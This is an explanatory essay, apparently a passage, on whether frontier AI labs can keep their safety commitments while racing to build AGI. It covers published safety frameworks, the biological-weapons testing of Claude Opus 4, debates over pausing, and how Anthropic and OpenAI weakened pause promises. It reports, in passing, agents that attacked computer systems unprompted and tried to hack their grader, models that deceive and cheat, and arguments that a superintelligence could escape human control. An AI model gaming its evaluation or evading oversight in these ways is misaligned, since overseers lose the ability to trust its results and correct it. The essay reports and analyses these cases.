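# Can AI labs scale responsibly while racing each other to build AGI?

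## What are the labs racing to build, and what have they promised?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Many of the companies have published policies on when they would add protections or stop. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

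Labs define AGI differently. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about jobs, so a system could meet it while still lacking some human abilities. The wording matters in practice because one of OpenAI's promises takes effect when a rival comes close to AGI.

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. As of December 2026, the competitors are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A lab that stops training stays at the frontier only until its rivals' next releases, so it has more to lose by stopping than, say, a drug company with a patent.

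Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion in April 2026, on par with OpenAI's. Valuations of that size depend heavily on expected income. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described OpenAI, which he runs, as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" (compute is the processing power used to train and run models). A lab in that position needs investors to keep believing in its next model. That belief also helps it hire, since labs pay researchers partly in shares.

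Customers can move quickly too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its AI. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28, and Desmarais reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. Near-equal valuations suggest that second place is worth a great deal and that the winner does not take everything, though they may only mean that investors do not know who will win.

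### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

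The structure is if-then. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the lab must have certain protections ready before it goes further. In practice that means five steps:

1. Name an ability that could cause a catastrophe. The most common choices are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.
2. Set a capability threshold, a level of that ability at which the existing protections no longer suffice.
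3. Test models against the threshold, usually before release and often during training. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, because a thief or a determined user would do the same.
4. Put safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Others, such as misuse filters, limit what users can get out of it.
5. Stop if the safeguards are not ready.

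METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies set conditions only for halting release.

If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a test finds a dangerous capability. Such commitments also let a lab promise to pause without pausing now, and the promise requires little of the lab until a model nears a threshold.

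Anthropic (2023) published the earliest framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. It dealt only with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

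| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing extra |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models at the time) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; usage rules; training models to refuse harmful requests |
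| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat; release only after expert testers fail to extract catastrophic help |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined | A definition before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It set the warning level for these tests below the dangerous level, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute can grow only fourfold before the next, which should catch it before it becomes dangerous.

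If a model hit the warning mark before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write a better test. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the protections existed. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

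In the 2023 text, Anthropic also said it would not count other companies' language models when assessing how much danger its own model added, because counting them would lead to a "race to the bottom". But it kept the right to loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose some of the company's directors. The company had to publish any change before acting on it. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, did the day-to-day checking and reported to the board and the Trust each quarter.

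OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that score was high or lower. A model that scored critical before safeguards could therefore stay in development if OpenAI judged that its safeguards lowered the score to high or below, so the limit depends largely on how well OpenAI can estimate the strength of its own safeguards.

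OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate made the decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations but could not block anything, and the board could reverse decisions. Changes to the framework went through the same process. OpenAI also promised independent third-party audits, at intervals set by the advisory group or when the company's leadership or board asked for them. OpenAI (2025) restated the limit on further development in a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

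### The biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. By then the company had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

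Anthropic described the main test in the system card, the technical report that accompanied the release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. By Anthropic's own analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

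By that number alone, the model was below the threshold. Every participant also had critical failures, meaning errors that would make a plan fail. But the groups were small and the scores had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could plausibly be above 2.8.

Other results were mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for positive evidence of ASL-3 ability, and 0.72 on the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and below the 27 that would have triggered concern. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and saw substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. US and UK government institutes ran their own tests before release.

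Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied the ASL-3 safeguards without deciding whether the model needed them. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that read what goes into and comes out of Claude and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to find ways around them. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and new limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would make them slow to copy and a thief easier to catch.

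Anthropic never reached the last step, stopping, because it had started preparing after the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the safeguards were ready when the model was released. The case is decent evidence that a framework can get a lab to build protections before it is sure that it needs them. Whether a lab would hold back a finished model while a rival released one is a much harder question, which Anthropic did not have to answer in May 2025. Anthropic also set the thresholds and judged the results itself, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if it later decided that the model fell short of CBRN-3.

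### Other promises that bear on racing

OpenAI's oldest promise goes furthest. In its Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outsider to judge a rival's values, commitment to safety, or chances of success.

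The same Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. So the company promised both to lead and, under the right conditions, to give way. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause about giving way as part of a structure that would align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI can change its principles by itself, and Altman included no such clause in the April 2026 version. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before it proceeds.

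In July 2023 seven US companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, accepted the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would:

- test models internally and with outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased weights
- reward people who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated images and sound
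- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- prioritise research on harms to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

None of these promises requires a company to stop. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, meaning GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they didn't cover a model that only matched GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but no law required them to. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the agreement did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

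In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds. Each company agreed to set those thresholds, beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu.

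The signatories set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. They may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. They also agreed to publish how they were carrying out the commitments and to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, initially covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), the company runs "early warning" tests designed to flag a model before it reaches a threshold, then draws up a response plan and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind can change the framework on its own, expects it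 to evolve substantially, and brings in outside experts when it considers that appropriate.

The company is unusually direct about competition. It writes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. It also considers rivals' models when deciding whether a release is safe enough, reasoning that if a similarly capable model is already public with few safeguards, another release probably adds little risk. Anthropic had ruled out that argument in 2023.

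## Should a lab that fears AI help build it?

A safety framework governs how a lab builds AI. It doesn't settle whether a company that expects a possible catastrophe should build AI at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest argument that it should. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so one careful company can lower it for everybody. The argument has four premises:

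1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful lab does.
2. A careful lab at the frontier makes other labs more careful, through its example, its hiring, its published research and its influence on law.
3. That benefit outweighs the speed the lab adds to the race.
4. The lab would hold back if the danger became too great.

All four have to hold. A lab that improves its rivals' habits but also brings dangerous AI several years closer could easily leave the world worse off than if the lab had never existed.

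### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has a separate argument that doesn't depend on it being more careful than its rivals. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that society copes better with a series of gradually improving systems than with the sudden arrival of AGI, because people can see what AI does well and badly, governments have time to write rules, and the lab learns from how people use and misuse each version. He also argued that starting early makes progress more gradual, because if labs waited while chips became more plentiful, whoever started later could make a huge jump in capability at once.

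Rivals respond to each release too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried out a competitor within months. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the "big acceleration" of that winter, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. So gradual release makes each step smaller but can bring the steps closer together, and both affect how much time society has to adapt. Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the harms of release, including a faster and less safe race, came to outweigh the benefits, but he didn't say how OpenAI would know when they had.

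### Would someone else build it anyway?

It is hard to dispute that AI development would continue without any one lab. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs would carry on. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

People who want a halt for everyone dispute this wider claim. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded the same year, wants an international treaty that halts the most powerful training runs until researchers know how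 to make the resulting models safe. Under such a halt, no lab could argue that a rival would go ahead.

No major lab paused in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of study would now greatly reduce the risk. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is considerably more worried than Amodei, also says the letter urging a pause was a mistake. But a pause would also have allowed time for public debate, which Amodei now lists among the benefits, and governments could have used that time in 2023.

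Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. Writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

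By that standard, Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown was late but useful. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk endorsed it within hours and that President Trump denounced it two days later. The rival labs were more willing to slow down, at least in words, than the premise implies.

### Does a careful lab make its rivals more careful?

Anthropic's original reason for working at the frontier was research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from large models. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models. It is less clear that they need to work for a company that builds and sells these models, and Anthropic now gives outside evaluators employee-like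 access.

Research alone doesn't change what other labs do, either. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic had not explained why its rivals would pay any attention to its safety work, or discussed the strong incentives its founders and funders would face to speed up.

Amodei answers the first complaint with the "race to the top", his name for competition in which one lab's good safety practice pushes others to match it. He stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His most specific example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media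 sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the story is difficult to check because he refers to the practice only as "X".

The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Only Anthropic had one in September 2023, but twelve companies did by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that these frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York, so Anthropic's example also influenced the law.

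But METR and the governments behind the Seoul summit also pushed for frameworks, so Anthropic was not the only cause. Zhang and colleagues report that of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, eight had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. That fits Amodei's mechanism fairly well, because Chinese labs mostly don't compete with Anthropic for the same staff and customers, as OpenAI and Google do.

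The quickest case of one lab matching another's safety commitment came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman replied that OpenAI "will do the same", in a post Reece (2026) quoted that day in *Pacing the frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the practice is worth much without a government to enforce it. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Labs may copy weak safeguards as readily as strong ones, and probably more readily, because weak ones are easier to adopt.

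Even so, some of Anthropic's harsher critics accept that it has influenced other labs. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

### Is any lab careful enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that differences in care between labs barely matter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares note that training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, and that nobody designs or fully understands what ends up inside. They argue that the goals a system picks up this way will only roughly match the ones its makers wanted.

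A mismatch between an AI's goals and its developers' intentions is a nuisance in a weak system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would pursue its goals by means that people could not block and would have no reason to leave them the resources they need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure at this level to learn from it. If this argument is right, a lab with better tests and filters would fail in the same way as a careless one.

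Amodei disputed part of this in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the pessimists assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. A commenter under *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence with a hundred goals leads to the same result as one with a single goal. Yudkowsky uses one goal in his examples because it is easier to explain.

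Amodei's evidence comes from current models and Yudkowsky's argument is about much more capable ones, so neither really refutes the other. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that how we should judge Anthropic depends on who is right. If safety mainly takes operational excellence and people who care, he thinks Anthropic can probably manage it. If it takes much more than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". We can't learn which is true from a lab's good conduct, because the answer depends on how hard the technical problem is.

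### Is the benefit worth the added speed?

Amodei concedes the cost. The race to the top works better from the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

In 2023 Anthropic seemed to want to avoid leading the field. It wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei said in an interview that labs shouldn't race ahead or try to build models far bigger than everyone else's.

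Some people heard more than that in private. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled Amodei explaining in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early investor in Anthropic, also understood that the company had committed not to push the frontier meaningfully. A commenter in a forum discussion of the 2023 essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. Yet in a leaked pitch, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

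The dispute broke out in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its top version beat its peers on most common tests. Defenders pointed out that it did little better than the original GPT-4, except on a set of graduate-level science questions, and worse than a newer GPT-4. So Claude 3 by itself moved the frontier very little. An Anthropic employee also recalled that, even before joining, they had never believed the company had ruled out advancing the state of the art.

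Nobody pointed to a public promise, and there probably wasn't one. But several people left conversations with Anthropic believing the same thing, and that belief must have made the company more attractive to researchers who disliked racing.

By September 2026, Karpf was describing Anthropic as winning the race. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of criticisms. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled that episode better.

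Shaya Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, partly because of doubts that the company was making the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually considered it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the account of the early years is second-hand, but it fits the public record.

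Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race in three ways:

- It advances the frontier with its own models.
- Chinese labs train their models on Claude's outputs.
- Its success pushes OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Nobody knows how much time has been lost because of this. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. If rivals are that close behind, taking Anthropic out of the race might not delay dangerous AI by much. But the gaps are small partly because the labs keep pushing one another to go faster, and Zarkesh objects to that pressure.

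The same reasoning has also created new competitors. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and started Anthropic. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered xAI in Nevada and, later that month, signed the pause letter. In July he announced xAI as a safer alternative to the existing labs.

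The founders had mixed motives, and Google might have reached the same point alone, so this history doesn't prove that progress would otherwise have been slower. But it does expose a weakness in the argument, because anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can use it, and they can't all be right. Zarkesh adds that the argument gives a lab a reason to think badly of its rivals, because the more trustworthy they look, the harder it is to justify racing them.

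### Would Anthropic stop?

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. That is a high bar for stopping, since a lab could have serious doubts about its next model and still believe safe AI is possible in principle.

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said that if AI safety proved unsolvable, it would gather the evidence and warn the world so that the development of dangerous AI could be prevented. If safety proved nearly unsolvable, the response could be to halt AI progress while everyone worked on the problem. Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in one of these situations unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

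It also warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed. So a lab has to recognise the danger in time and be willing to stop, and the people judging the evidence have a great deal to lose by stopping. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies focus more on beating their rivals than on safety. Since February 2026, Anthropic's own policy has not committed it to a unilateral pause.

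Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms in October 2026 with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. They included strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The clash with the department also won Claude some customers. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier, which it kept throughout.

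### Critics who doubt the motive or the danger

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accused the company of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

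More than 1,000 people signed, including Soares, three leaders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.

Anthropic does warn about the technology it is building. But a company that sincerely believed all four premises would also warn about self-improving AI, work on it and raise enormous sums, so outsiders can't tell from this conduct whether a lab is sincere or cynical. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay going public. Sincerity matters most for the promise to stop, which outsiders have to take on trust, whereas the race to the top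 could work even if the leader only wanted good publicity.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, complains instead that Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

Others think there is no catastrophe to prevent. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that researchers needed a hint of a design for AI smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people. He has also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, made the same accusation in 2025. The Washington Examiner opinion piece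 *The real AI doomsday scenario?* defends open-source models, which anyone can download, against Amodei's warnings. The accusation of regulatory capture has some force against rules that would restrict free models competing with Claude, but less against California's law, which applies only to large developers, including Anthropic. Later events have made LeCun's confidence about the danger harder to defend. In 2026, by Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them.

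## Have the labs kept their safety promises under competition?

Debate over the value of these promises began within weeks of the first one. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier spent three years at MIRI, wrote on the forum LessWrong that responsible scaling policies were "pauses done right". He welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought it lacked a concrete policy. He thought that under a good scaling policy, everybody would know in advance what would start a pause and what would end it.

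Simeon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied that the policies were risk management done wrong. In aviation or nuclear power, a company states the maximum probability of an accident it will tolerate, then shows that its risk is below that level. Anthropic's policy gave no such number and left Anthropic to interpret words like "unlikely".

Hubinger never said scaling policies were sufficient, and Campos wanted better ones, so their positions were closer than their slogans suggested. Much depended on whether a lab would keep its policy when doing so meant giving something up. Since then, the labs have broken few written promises outright; more often, they have rewritten a promise before it took effect.

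### How Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, lists the earlier revisions. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between tests from three months to six and dropped its sixfold safety margin. It explained that frequent testing had interfered with better testing, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence. Neither change looks like a response to rivals.

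In 2025, Anthropic weakened two safety promises shortly before they would have applied. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. On May 14, eight days before that release, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing model weights. Anthropic reasoned that biological misuse would more likely come from many users getting past the filters than from a few employees stealing the weights. That reasoning is sensible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic based the change on the threat or on the security it had ready.

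Version 3.0 went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared it with the previous version for GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. The main differences are:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause; delays only in certain competitive situations |
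| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Public safety goals and reports; the written case becomes an industry recommendation |
| Existing biological and chemical safeguards | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or stronger, whatever rivals do |

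Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that if one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It gave up the promise because it expected a conflict with competition, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

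An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
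- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation most people worry about in a race. Anthropic itself also decides which situation it is in, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

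The old promise also had an exception, since the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause commitment was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

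Anthropic's safeguards still depend on its rivals, but the 2026 revision changed the default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters because the old policy would have required Anthropic to justify going ahead.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report will explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the danger. If that reasoning depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical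 internal AI development work. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. It must use an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's revised policy but later accepted it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about that than to keep a promise it won't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a strong reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have meant stopping.

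They still see a loss, because a leading lab that stopped work would alarm governments in a way no report could, particularly a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. And they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by then.

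The defence from honesty is fair to Anthropic's conduct in 2026, but it makes the company's 2023 commitment harder to justify. Hubinger's case for scaling policies depended on labs making commitments early and then being held to them. If Anthropic's commitment was never realistic, the people who joined or praised the company because of it were crediting it for something it was not going to do.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

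OpenAI made its own policy conditional on other developers' safeguards ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. High means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means it creates a new route. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

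These conditions are stricter than they look, since OpenAI can't act on a rumour or loosen its safeguards in secret. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If several labs adopted the same clause, one reckless release could let all of them lower their safeguards to just above the reckless lab's level. OpenAI also lists rivals' deployments as a factor for its advisers to weigh when judging any model's safeguards, and the requirement to announce changes publicly doesn't apply to those routine judgements.

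The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI argued that the problem needs solutions across society and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which sets about the same bar as Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, rejects this argument and notes that the 2023 framework had a Critical level for models that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the AI Lab Watch blog, is more positive about the structure and welcomes the new attention to AI that misbehaves inside the company, but calls the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate" because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

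Two passages in OpenAI's framework became important in 2026. In one, OpenAI said that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In the other, it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Missed and disputed promises

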